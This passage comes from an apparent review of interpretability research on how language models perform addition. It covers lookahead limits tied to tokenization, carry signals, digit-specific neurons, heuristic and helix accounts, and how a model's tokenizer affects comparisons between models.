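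The six-digit test also has no group in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 and nothing carries. For single-digit models, comparing two such groups showed that the units digits had an influence. Without that comparison, a model that ignores the distant digits can't be distinguished from one that merely leans towards not carrying.

Limited lookahead can't explain all of Llama 3's errors on sums of several three-digit numbers. For example, Llama 3 writes the answer to 512 + 447 + 368 + 605 = 1932 as 193|2. Only the units column lies beyond the first token, and no column to its right can change its carry, so a lookahead of one digit is enough for any four-digit answer. Yet Llama 3's accuracy without a solved example fell from 99.2% with two operands to 95.5% with three, 59.5% with four and 25.9% with five. Nearly all sums of four or five three-digit numbers have four digits, so most of this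 decline must have another cause. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models see few sums with many operands in training, which may explain the decline here too.

### Gemma 2 2B makes fewer errors than the rule predicts

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports a much larger test of a model that tokenizes each digit separately. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B answered 319,972 additions, nearly all the possible sums of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit answer, and got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong. Guessing whether the units digits produce a carry whenever the tens digits add up to 9 would give an error rate of about 5%. Always assuming no carry in those cases would give about 4%, or roughly 12,600 errors. Gemma must therefore have used the units digits in most of the sums where the first answer digit depended on them.

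As expected, all but one of its errors had a wrong hundreds digit, and about two-thirds also had a wrong tens digit. The revised version of *The Lookahead Limitation* suggests why a first mistake can affect later digits. When a model starts the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with a 3, it tends to continue with 91 instead of 01, which keeps the result close to the correct answer.

This error rate is far below the one Baeumel and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 2B, which got 7.8% of hundreds digits wrong without a solved example. They gave the model a bare sum to complete, while the larger test used a prompt that had it copy both operands before the equals sign. With that prompt, the instruction-tuned model made errors in only 1.7% of problems even without solved examples. Copying the operands gives the model more positions to compute in, so lookahead may depend on the prompt as well as the tokenizer.

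The same researchers then trained probes on the vector at the equals sign, using 800 problems. In the last few layers, the best probes identified the hundreds digit that Gemma was about to write about 92% of the time. Other probes identified the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, although Gemma's answer was wrong in about half of these problems. So the vector seems to contain information about the carry that the model does not use.

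The researchers conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than reading the operands and doing the addition themselves. Small networks could already read the operands' digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct answer became readable only in much later layers, so access to the operands wasn't enough to produce it.

The choice of problems may have made this easier. The model gets only 1% of all problems wrong, but these errors make up about half of the probes' data. Suppose a vector shows only that the hundreds digit is either 3 or 4, with 3 slightly more likely. In an ordinary sample 3 would usually be right, but most close calls like this in the probes' data are errors, so a probe can learn to answer 4. It would then recover the correct digit from the model's uncertainty, without any direct information about the carry.

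### A graded carry signal in Qwen3-4B

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe that uncertainty in more detail. They studied Qwen3-4B, which also uses single digits, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

They call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

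Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with standard deviation σ. A small error doesn't affect the carry when Φ is 1.51, but can easily change it when Φ is 0.98 or 1.02. The error rate should peak when Φ is near a whole number and almost vanish when Φ is halfway between them. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern, with a best fit of σ ≈ 0.05. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with σ at about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively.

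The fit leaves many errors unexplained. Noise of this size should make at most about 4% of digits wrong, but Qwen3-4B got about 14% wrong in a test of a method for correcting its answers. Carries seem to be its main weakness. Combining a probe's estimate of the column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true column sum with a probe's estimate of the carry did so only 90.5% of the time.

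Wen and colleagues also tested whether changing the signal changes the answer. They took digits that the model wrote correctly and for which the current column's sum ended in the same digit. They grouped these by the carry into that column and computed the direction from the average vector for one carry to the average for the next. Moving a vector along this direction changed the output from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 4. Vectors with Φ near a whole number needed a smaller shift than others. But they intervened in the last layer, where the same direction also separates the output 4 from the output 5. The result confirms that the model was close to choosing the right digit when it made errors, but it is weak evidence about how the model computed the carry.

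### Whether both accounts can hold

The same sums are hard under both the one-digit rule and the carry potential. For the hundreds digit, 147 + 293 has Φ = 1.40, well between two whole numbers, while the harder sum 147 + 255 has Φ = 1.02, close to a whole number. Unlike the rule, which ignores the more distant columns, the formula for Φ includes all of them.

The Qwen3-4B results don't show that the model uses every column to the right. With three operands, the third column to the right changes Φ by at most 0.027, about half the size of the noise, and later columns change it even less. The fit would look almost the same if the model ignored everything beyond the second column.

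Even the second column may not be necessary. Suppose a model uses only the next column's sum and assumes an average value for the rest. With three operands and random digits, the error in its estimate of Φ would have a standard deviation of 0.05, exactly the noise that Wen and colleagues measured. Its errors would also cluster around whole numbers. The result from their carry probe is similarly ambiguous. The probe was right 96.8% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of each carry, but the next column alone would give about 96%. Both accounts can therefore hold for Qwen3-4B, which could have a graded signal about as precise as one digit of lookahead.

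Sums of two numbers provide the evidence against a strict one-digit limit. When the tens digits add up to 9, that limit would give 50% accuracy whether or not the units carry. In Baeumel and colleagues' test, Gemma 2 2B scored 68% when the units carried and 75% when they didn't. Noise of 0.05 would give 69% and 76%. This close match may be partly luck, because the value of 0.05 comes from another model and longer sums, and Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits of an answer follow a different pattern. Noise of about 0.02 would roughly match the average scores of the two more accurate Gemma models.

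A graded signal also explains why the units digits seem to matter only sometimes. In 190 + 200, Φ is 0.90, so noise of 0.05 would rarely push it past 1. In 195 + 204, Φ is 0.99, and the model would carry by mistake about 40% of the time. Bie and colleagues' model of long sums leaves out this difference because it assumes the same chance of error at every close carry.

The two accounts make different predictions when the tens digits add up to exactly 10. In 150 + 250, Φ is 1.00, so a noisy estimate would fall below 1 half the time, while the one-digit rule always predicts a carry. Baeumel and colleagues' group of direct carries includes sums like this, and the single-digit models got 99% to 100% of that group right. A graded signal with noise of 0.05 would predict 97% or 98%, which is too close to the observed accuracy to distinguish with 100 problems.

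With more operands, the noise grows faster than ignoring a column can explain. Ignoring the second column would raise σ only to about 0.06 for four or five operands, but Wen and colleagues measured 0.12 and 0.25. An error of 0.25 in Φ is the same as miscounting the next column by two or three. An error that large makes even a one-digit lookahead unreliable, which may be why models with single-digit tokens fell below Baeumel and colleagues' prediction on the longest lists of numbers.

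All three models in the Qwen study use single-digit tokens. Wen and colleagues expect a similar signal in models with longer tokens but did not look for one. Such a signal would fit Llama 3's errors on six-digit sums. In 111,382 + 111,634, the right-hand tokens add to 1016, so Φ for the first answer token is 1.016, close to a whole number. In 111,721 + 111,435, which has a direct carry, Φ is 1.156. A noisy estimate of the next token's sum would therefore produce the errors that Baeumel and colleagues attribute to a one-digit lookahead.

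## Interventions on the components that produce the answer

Researchers intervene on a model's components while it adds to find out which ones produce the answer. Nearly all of this work studies models that use one token for each operand and one for the answer. Several groups agree on roughly where these models add, but they describe the calculation differently. There is much less evidence about pretrained models that use single-digit tokens.

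### Sorting neurons by digit position

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector at the current position. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer.

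They gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, each preceded by one solved example. All the answers had three digits, and no column carried. They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. To find neurons for the units digit, they sorted the problems by their pair of units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong together because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score,

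F = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²,

where n_c is the number of problems with the digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those problems, and μ is its mean on all problems. The score is high if the activation differs a lot between digit pairs but little between problems with the same pair.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 and 1.9 on two problems whose units digits are 7 and 1, and 0.1 and −0.1 on two problems whose units digits are 2 and 3. The means of the two pairs are 2 and 0, and the overall mean is 1. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 0.04, so the neuron scores 100 for units. Now suppose the problems with activations 2.1 and −0.1 share one pair of hundreds digits, and the problems with 1.9 and 0.1 share another. When the problems are grouped by hundreds digits, both means are 1, so the neuron scores 0 for hundreds.

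Real neurons are much less clear-cut. Baeumel and colleagues tried score thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 for including a neuron in a group. The digit pair accounts for F/(1 + F) of the variation in a neuron with score F, which is a third at 0.5 and half at 1. A neuron that ignored the units digits would score about 0.06 by chance, so even the lowest threshold selects neurons that respond to the digits.

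With thresholds of 0.7 or more, the three groups overlapped by less than 2%. This follows largely from the way the score works, though Baeumel and colleagues see it as a first sign that the model handles the digits separately. The digits in the three columns vary independently, so the shares of a neuron's variation that they account for can't add up to much more than 100%. To be in two groups at a threshold of 0.7, a neuron would need two columns to account together for at least 82% of its variation.

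The groups are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B responding to a particular digit position at the thresholds that worked best. A neuron can respond to a digit without contributing to the answer, so the score only identifies candidates.

### From 578 to 573

Baeumel and colleagues tested the candidates with interchange interventions. In one example, they ran the model on 261 + 512 = 773 and saved the activations of the units neurons at the last token. They then ran it on 347 + 231, which it would normally answer with 578, and replaced the same neurons' activations with the saved ones. The rest of the network ran as usual. The model answered 573, with the 3 from 1 + 2 in place of the 8 from 7 + 1.

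This example shows that the hundreds digit stayed the same, but it can't show that the tens digit did, because 578 and 773 both have a 7 there. The main tests avoid this problem by using pairs of problems that share one operand and differ in every digit of the other, such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. If the neuron groups work as proposed, swapping the units neurons should change 579 to 575, swapping the tens neurons should change it to 589, and swapping the hundreds neurons should change it to 679.

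The table gives the results for 200 pairs that differ in the second operand. The middle columns show changes in probability, in percentage points. "Other mixtures" are answers that combine digits from the two sums in an unintended way, including the complete second answer. The last column is the share of problems in which the model's answer changed from the original to the intended one.

| Model | Neurons swapped | Original answer | Intended answer | Other mixtures | Anything else | Flip rate |
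|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | units | −79 | +31 | +18 | +30 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | tens | −57 | +23 | +8 | +26 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | hundreds | −77 | +46 | +7 | +25 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | units | −37 | +23 | +6 | +7 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | tens | −29 | +18 | +3 | +8 | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | hundreds | −41 | +30 | +2 | +9 | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | units | −86 | +28 | +24 | +35 | 44% |
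| OLMo 2 7B | tens | −83 | +43 | +11 | +29 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | hundreds | −78 | +37 | +6 | +34 | 51.5% |

In every row, the intended answer gained more than all the other mixtures combined. This is good evidence that different neurons influence different digits. If the groups were interchangeable, swapping the units neurons would change the hundreds digit as often as the units digit.

But the separation is far from clean. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons moved almost as much probability to answers that fit neither sum as to the intended answer. In OLMo 2 7B, it moved more to the answers that fit neither sum. Llama 3 70B usually kept its original answer, so either its neuron groups leave out much of what determines a digit or other parts of the network can do the same job. Baeumel and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best for each group, so the thresholds differ from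 row to row. Changing the first operand instead of the second gave similar results, with flip rates of 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5% for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B.

Another test used activations from a sum that carries. In 347 + 415 = 762, the units add up to 12. When the activations of the units neurons from this problem replaced those in 347 + 231 = 578, the model's output shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no one carried into the tens. A carry would have given 582. Replacing the activations of the tens neurons with those from a sum that carries into the hundreds gave the same kind of result.

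Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. The result is evidence against a procedure like column addition, in which the units neurons pass a carry to the tens neurons. But they selected the neurons using problems without carries, so the units group would not have included a neuron that becomes active only when the units carry. The test therefore can't show whether such neurons affect the tens digit.

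### Gemma 2 9B at the first digit

The three models in the table output 578 as one token. In an appendix, *Modular Arithmetic* applies the same method to Gemma 2 9B, which must output the 5 first. Information about the operands reaches the last token of the prompt around layer 28. From there to the final layer, the hundreds group contains 70% to 90% of all neurons. The tens group is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically. The units group is empty because no neuron passed the threshold.

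Baeumel and colleagues intervened only on the hundreds group. The probability of the new hundreds digit rose by 87 to 92 percentage points, which they call somewhat trivial. Replacing up to 90% of the neurons in a layer nearly replaces its whole output, so the answer would probably change even if those neurons had no special role. They suggest that the tens group checks whether a carry affects the hundreds digit, but they did not test this.

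Baeumel and colleagues have since described these results in two ways. *Modular Arithmetic* states in its abstract that circuits for individual digit positions exist regardless of the tokenizer. Their 2026 paper on output tokens states that models with multi-digit tokens have three of these pathways, while models with single-digit tokens have only one. The Gemma results fit the second description better, since one group dominates, the tens group is present for a few layers, and the third is missing. That description still leaves out the tens group, whose role is unknown.

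Gemma's accuracy on sums whose tens digits add up to 9 showed that it uses the units digits to some extent, even though no units group was found. The units digits could affect many neurons slightly and still account for less than the 29% of variation that the lowest threshold requires. Also, when Gemma writes the hundreds digit, the units matter only if they cause a carry, and the problems used to select neurons had no carries.

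It's also unclear what "one pathway" means after the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues measured activations only at the end of the prompt and didn't repeat the test after Gemma had written the 5. Gemma may use the same neurons for each digit in turn, or different ones. If it uses the same ones, they would be specialized for the next digit and not for the hundreds, and the idea of a circuit for each digit position would not apply to Gemma.

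The contrast between three pathways and one also depends on a single model with single-digit tokens, Gemma 2 9B. The difference is large and has a plausible cause, since Gemma doesn't need the later digits yet. But Gemma differs from the other three models in much more than its tokenizer.

### Tracing where the calculation happens

*Modular Arithmetic* examines only the layers that receive both operands, an approach that goes back to *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). Stolfo et al. used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They ran a model on two questions that differ only in their operands, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "How much is 20 plus 15?". In the second run, they replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block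 with its output from the first run, and repeated this for every layer and position.

If r is the answer to the first question and r′ the answer to the second, the indirect effect of a block is

IE = ½ [(p\*(r) − p(r)) / p(r) + (p(r′) − p\*(r′)) / p\*(r′)],

where p and p\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the replacement raises the probability of r from 2% to 10% and lowers that of r′ from 60% to 30%, the two fractions are 4 and 1, and the indirect effect is 2.5.

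In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, intervening on the first feed-forward block had a large effect at the operands' tokens. At the last token, interventions on attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and on feed-forward blocks around layer 20 had large effects. Stolfo and colleagues infer that attention copies the operands to the last token, where the later feed-forward blocks compute the answer.

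To check this, they compared questions with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Blocks that carry information about the operands should still have an effect, but blocks that carry only the result should not. When the answers differed, feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feed-forward blocks, and this fell to 4.4% when the answers were the same. Both figures use a logarithmic scale. The pattern of effects in the attention blocks changed little, as the explanation predicts. When the model only had to retrieve a number from the question without calculating, the late feed-forward blocks accounted for 8.7%.

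Stolfo and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 300 because larger ones could take several tokens. They also tested Llama 1 7B and Goat, a version of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. Both split numbers into single digits, so a two-digit answer has no single token whose probability the formula could use, and the researchers allowed only one-digit answers for these models. The late feed-forward blocks again stood out, and their share fell from 36.1% to 7.5% in Llama 1. However, two positive numbers whose sum is below ten must have one digit each, so the additions never required these models to combine several digit tokens into a number.

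### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the late feed-forward blocks neuron by neuron in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and the answers fit in one token. In Llama 3 8B, the study first confirmed the operands' route to the last token. One attention head in layer 16 copies the first operand there, and one in layer 15 copies the second. *Modular Arithmetic* later found that the operands arrive in these same layers.

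The answer depends on relatively few neurons. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much replacing their activations changed the answer. The top 200 in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Baeumel and colleagues selected far more neurons for their digit groups in the same model, roughly 60%. This suggests that many neurons in those groups respond to a digit without much affecting the answer.

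Many of the important neurons follow a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even operand, a result with a particular remainder, or a pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. No single rule determines the answer, and even a range of 150 to 180 combined with a last digit of 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178. The correct token gets the highest score because it satisfies more of the active rules than any other.

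An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. The test was fairly lenient, because there were many candidate rules and a rule counted as a match if it applied to 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron. Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons that matched a given rule, accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

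The rules also help to explain errors. On problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the matching neurons gave less total support to the correct answer, either because they failed to activate when they should have or because they favoured the correct token too weakly. A lack of matching neurons does not explain the errors, since these problems had slightly more of them than the problems the model got right.

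Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of these rules are parts of a digit-by-digit calculation. When they plotted the activations of the highest-scoring neurons in their groups, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results between 900 and 999. This fits their account, but they looked at only a small selection of neurons. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 doesn't fit neatly into one group, because its rule depends on both the hundreds and the tens digit.

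### Helices and the clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do follow an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on additions with operands from 0 to 99. They propose that the vector at an operand's token is close to a point on a generalized helix,

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

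with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted separately for each layer, places these nine values in the residual stream. The sines and cosines are positions on four clocks like those in FoNE, and the first entry adds a straight line along which numbers increase.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model then adds in the way that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks trained on modular addition, known as the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, this takes three steps:

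1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy helix(a) and helix(b) to the last token.
2. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into helix(a + b).
3. Feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn helix(a + b) into scores for the possible answers.

The sum of 47 and 58 is 105. All four periods divide 100, so every clock shows the same position for 105 as for 5. Only the straight line distinguishes the two, so the clocks alone can't add numbers in this range.

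To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an operand's vector with one from another problem and measured how much this raised the score of that problem's answer. The real vector raised it by 8.34, the fitted helix alone by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. At the last token, the helix for a + b also worked well in place of the real vector.

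The evidence for the middle step is weaker. The clocks could combine through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network. They found that periodic functions of a, b and a + b described the inputs of the most important neurons fairly well. Replacing the real inputs with these functions preserved about 75% of performance.

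GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. It got 19.5% of the problems wrong, and when its wrong answer was a number, that number was off by exactly 10 about 74% of the time. These errors more likely come from the last step than from missed carries, because answers that were too low by 10 were no more common when the units carried. The final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so an answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the correct one.

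The clock and heuristics accounts overlap. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could use the clock with period 10, and one that favours a range could use the straight line and the clock with period 100. The accounts differ in whether they describe most neurons with one compact formula or as a looser collection of rules. For GPT-J, the clock account has strong support. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect at the last token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm. Neurons in the closely related Llama 3 8B also have activation patterns that the two researchers did not find in GPT-J. The heuristics account is probably the better description of the Llama models for now, though it is also easier to fit to the evidence because it allows many kinds of rule.

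A general algorithm for addition should also work outside plain sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found a language model using the same circuit for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts the months into numbers and adds them in base 10. A collection of rules could also be reused this way, but rules memorized for particular arithmetic prompts would be less likely to work for months.

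### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers. They found two parallel pathways, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. The second works like a table of memorized sums. For example, a feature that responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5. In 36 + 59, this pathway supplies the final 5, and the estimate has to be close enough to select 95 over 85 and 105.

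This split resembles the one in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, where slow waves gave the size of the answer and fast waves gave its remainders. It also means Haiku doesn't need an explicit carry for such sums, because if the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the only number within 5 of the estimate that has the right last digit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found components similar to Claude's in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some neurons track the units digit of a sum, its tens digit, or its remainder after division by a number other than 10. These neurons contributed to the model's answers on problems covering all pairs of operands from 0 to 99. The tens-digit neurons suggest that Llama represents more than a sum's rough size and last digit, which fits the digit groups in *Modular Arithmetic* better than a strict division into two pathways.

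### Small transformers that add digit by digit

Researchers understand digit-by-digit addition best in small models trained only on addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that divides the task into parallel streams, one per digit, and uses different algorithms for different digit positions. They also identified a rare kind of sum on which the model's loss is high.

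Some of this structure follows from the architecture. Because the model has only one layer, its attention can read the embeddings of earlier tokens but not intermediate results computed at those positions, so it can't compute a carry at one position and retrieve it at the next. It has to derive each answer digit directly from the operands and any digits it has already written.

"Parallel" also means something different for the small transformer than for Llama 3. In Llama 3, separate neurons influence the three digits at one position in one forward pass. In the small transformer, all positions share one feed-forward block, and each digit of the answer comes from a different position. If Gemma 2 9B uses the same neurons for every digit in turn, it may resemble the small transformer more than it resembles Llama 3 in this respect.

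A circuit in a small model can also serve a second operation. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied the weights of an accurate six-digit addition model into a larger one and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The new model used the inserted circuits for both operations. Llama 3 8B seems to share less between the two. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for addition overlapped with the top 100 for subtraction by only 9% to 20%, depending on the digit position. The small model already had working addition circuits when it began learning subtraction, which made reuse likely, whereas Llama 3 learned both operations from text.

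### What depends on single-token numbers

| Study | Models | Numbers | Tokens per operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B | operands and answers from 1 to 300 | one |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Llama 1 7B, Goat | one-digit answers | one for each answer |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | operands from 0 to 300 | one |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | operands from 0 to 99 | one |
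| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | small numbers | probably one |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | three digits, no carries | one |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Gemma 2 9B | three digits, no carries | three |
| Quirke and Barez | one-layer transformer | several digits | one per digit |

The general route, in which attention gathers the operands and later feed-forward blocks compute the answer, depends least on the tokenizer because it only requires the information to reach the position where the model produces the answer. With single-digit tokens, attention has to collect several digits for each operand instead of one vector for the whole number. The experiments on Llama 1 left this step out for addition.

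The heuristics account depends more heavily on each number being a single token. Nikankin and colleagues identified the answers a neuron favours from the scores it gives to the tokens for 0 to 999. A model with single-digit tokens has only ten number tokens, so a neuron for results from 150 to 180 could at most promote a 1 when the model produces the first digit. It would then look like a neuron for all results from 100 to 199. Nikankin and colleagues caution that analysing such models might lead to different conclusions.

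The helix account requires a vector that represents the whole operand. With single-digit tokens, no embedding represents 47, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B must therefore use additional algorithms to combine the digits. Even after combining them, the model doesn't need the complete helix for a + b to write the first digit of the answer.

In Haiku, tokenization affects when the last-digit pathway is needed. If 95 is one token, the model has to compute the 5 in the same forward pass as the 9. If it wrote 9 and 5 separately, the units digits would affect the first pass only through their carry. The same reasoning explains why Gemma didn't need a units group at the first digit but Llama 3 did.

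None of the accounts of pretrained models covers sums in which one three-digit chunk carries into the next, like the six-digit sums that Llama 3 had trouble with. The clocks, rules and digit groups found so far describe only what happens within one answer token, even in models that split numbers into three-digit chunks.

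## Whether a finding on one tokenizer holds for another

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how their models tokenize numbers, while 83 compared models that give each digit its own token with models that put several digits in one token, without mentioning the difference.

### How the survey counted

Baeumel and colleagues searched the titles of papers at four computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) for "math", "numer", "number" and "arithmetic". They kept the matches in which language models solve numerical problems themselves and the tokenizer could affect the results. This excluded, for example, papers on pure logic and papers in which the model only translates a problem into code for another program. They also left out borderline cases.

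For each remaining paper, they listed the models, searched the text for "token" and read every passage they found. They classified an open model as single-digit if the only whole numbers with their own tokens are 0 to 9, and as multi-digit if larger numbers have them too. A paper counts as a comparison across schemes if it tests at least one model of each type.

| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
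| mentions number tokenization | 11 |
| compares both types without mentioning it | 83 |
| tests only one type without mentioning it | 20 |
| can't be classified, because a model's tokenizer isn't public | 6 |

Eleven is a generous count, because two of those papers mention tokenization only as background, and only three compare models with different schemes and discuss what that means for the comparison. The two categories are also coarse. GPT-2 and Llama 3 both count as multi-digit although they split numbers differently, so a paper that compares them could be among the 20 with only one type.

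The count doesn't show how many conclusions are wrong. The tokenizer may hardly matter when models solve word problems with small numbers and reason in writing, but it could determine which model scores higher when they add long numbers without written steps. Baeumel and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the effect because the papers don't report the tokenization. But they classified the models in all but six of the 109 papers that don't report it, so readers can usually look it up. Even if a paper named the scheme, readers still wouldn't know how much the tokenizer changed the scores.

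### What else differs between Llama 3 and Gemma

*TokSuite* warns against comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3 to learn about their tokenizers, because the models also differ in training data, training length and architecture. Such differences can have a large effect even when models share a tokenizer. On sums like 246 + 155, where the hundreds digit depends on the units, accuracy on that digit differed by 26 points between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which share a tokenizer, but by only 6 points between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, which use different ones.

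A detailed pattern in the errors is better evidence of a tokenizer's effect than a difference in accuracy. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 tend to shift an operand by three places and Gemini by one. Differences in size or training data might make one model less accurate than another, but they wouldn't obviously make each model's shifts exactly one token long.

Tokenizers differ in more than how they split numbers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 pairs of tokenizers that each differed in one design choice. The largest change in how well the models predicted text came from building the tokenizer's vocabulary from English text alone. Llama 3's and Qwen's tokenizers have different vocabularies as well as different digit rules, so comparing two otherwise identical models trained with them would not isolate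 the effect of the digit rule.

The digit rule itself changes several things at once. Moving from left-to-right groups to single digits makes tokens shorter and also lines up their place values. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026), a study of words in Amharic and Hausa, proves that two trained models can't separate two such effects. It adds a reference tokenizer that differs in only one of them. For numbers, right-to-left groups can play that role, because they use as many tokens as left-to-right groups but line up. If S is a model's accuracy, then

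S(single) − S(L2R) = [S(R2L) − S(L2R)] + [S(single) − S(R2L)].

On five-digit problems, Hugging Face's models scored 14% with single digits, 3% with left-to-right groups and 5% with right-to-left groups. Alignment accounts for 2 points of the 11-point difference between single digits and left-to-right groups. The other 9 come from everything else that changed, including the single-digit model's different vocabulary and greater depth.

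### Training again with only the tokenizer changed

The cleanest experiment would train two models on the same text, with digit rules that differ only in whether they include `{1,3}`, and then examine how each model adds. Baeumel and colleagues' two-by-two experiment and the six-digit addition runs in *Convergent Evolution* were similar but small. Both used models trained only on addition, so they provide little evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

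*TokSuite* offers material for a larger test. Its fourteen models have about one billion parameters each, not counting embeddings, and include versions with the tokenizers of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The networks started from the same weights, and any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same embedding. *TokSuite* measures only the models' answers, but a researcher could run the same probe on the versions with Llama's and Qwen's tokenizers. However, the models trained on web text, much of it chosen for educational value, with no special emphasis on mathematics, so they may add too poorly to have a circuit worth studying. *TokEval* trained a second set of models on mathematics and code, and those models would suit the question better.

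### Moving a trained model to a new tokenizer

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers change the tokenizer of a finished model. One method is distillation, which trains a copy with the new tokenizer (the student) to match the original model (the teacher). The two models' tokens don't correspond one to one, so *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) finds stretches of text that both tokenizers can represent and trains the student to give each stretch the same total probability as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher writes 578 as one token with a probability of 90%. A student that uses one token per digit could match this by giving the 5 a probability of 98%, the 7 that follows it 97% and the 8 after that 95%, because 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

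This would test whether an existing mechanism persists when the tokens change, not what a new model would learn. The method can also train the copy's internal vectors to match the teacher's. A study of mechanisms would have to leave out that option, because the training would itself create similarities between the two models.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) changes a model's tokenizer by replacing only its embeddings. It builds each missing embedding by combining the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies share. In a transplant between Mistral NeMo and Qwen, which both split numbers into single digits, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 82.6% to 78.0%. When the models split numbers differently, accuracy fell by more than 70%.

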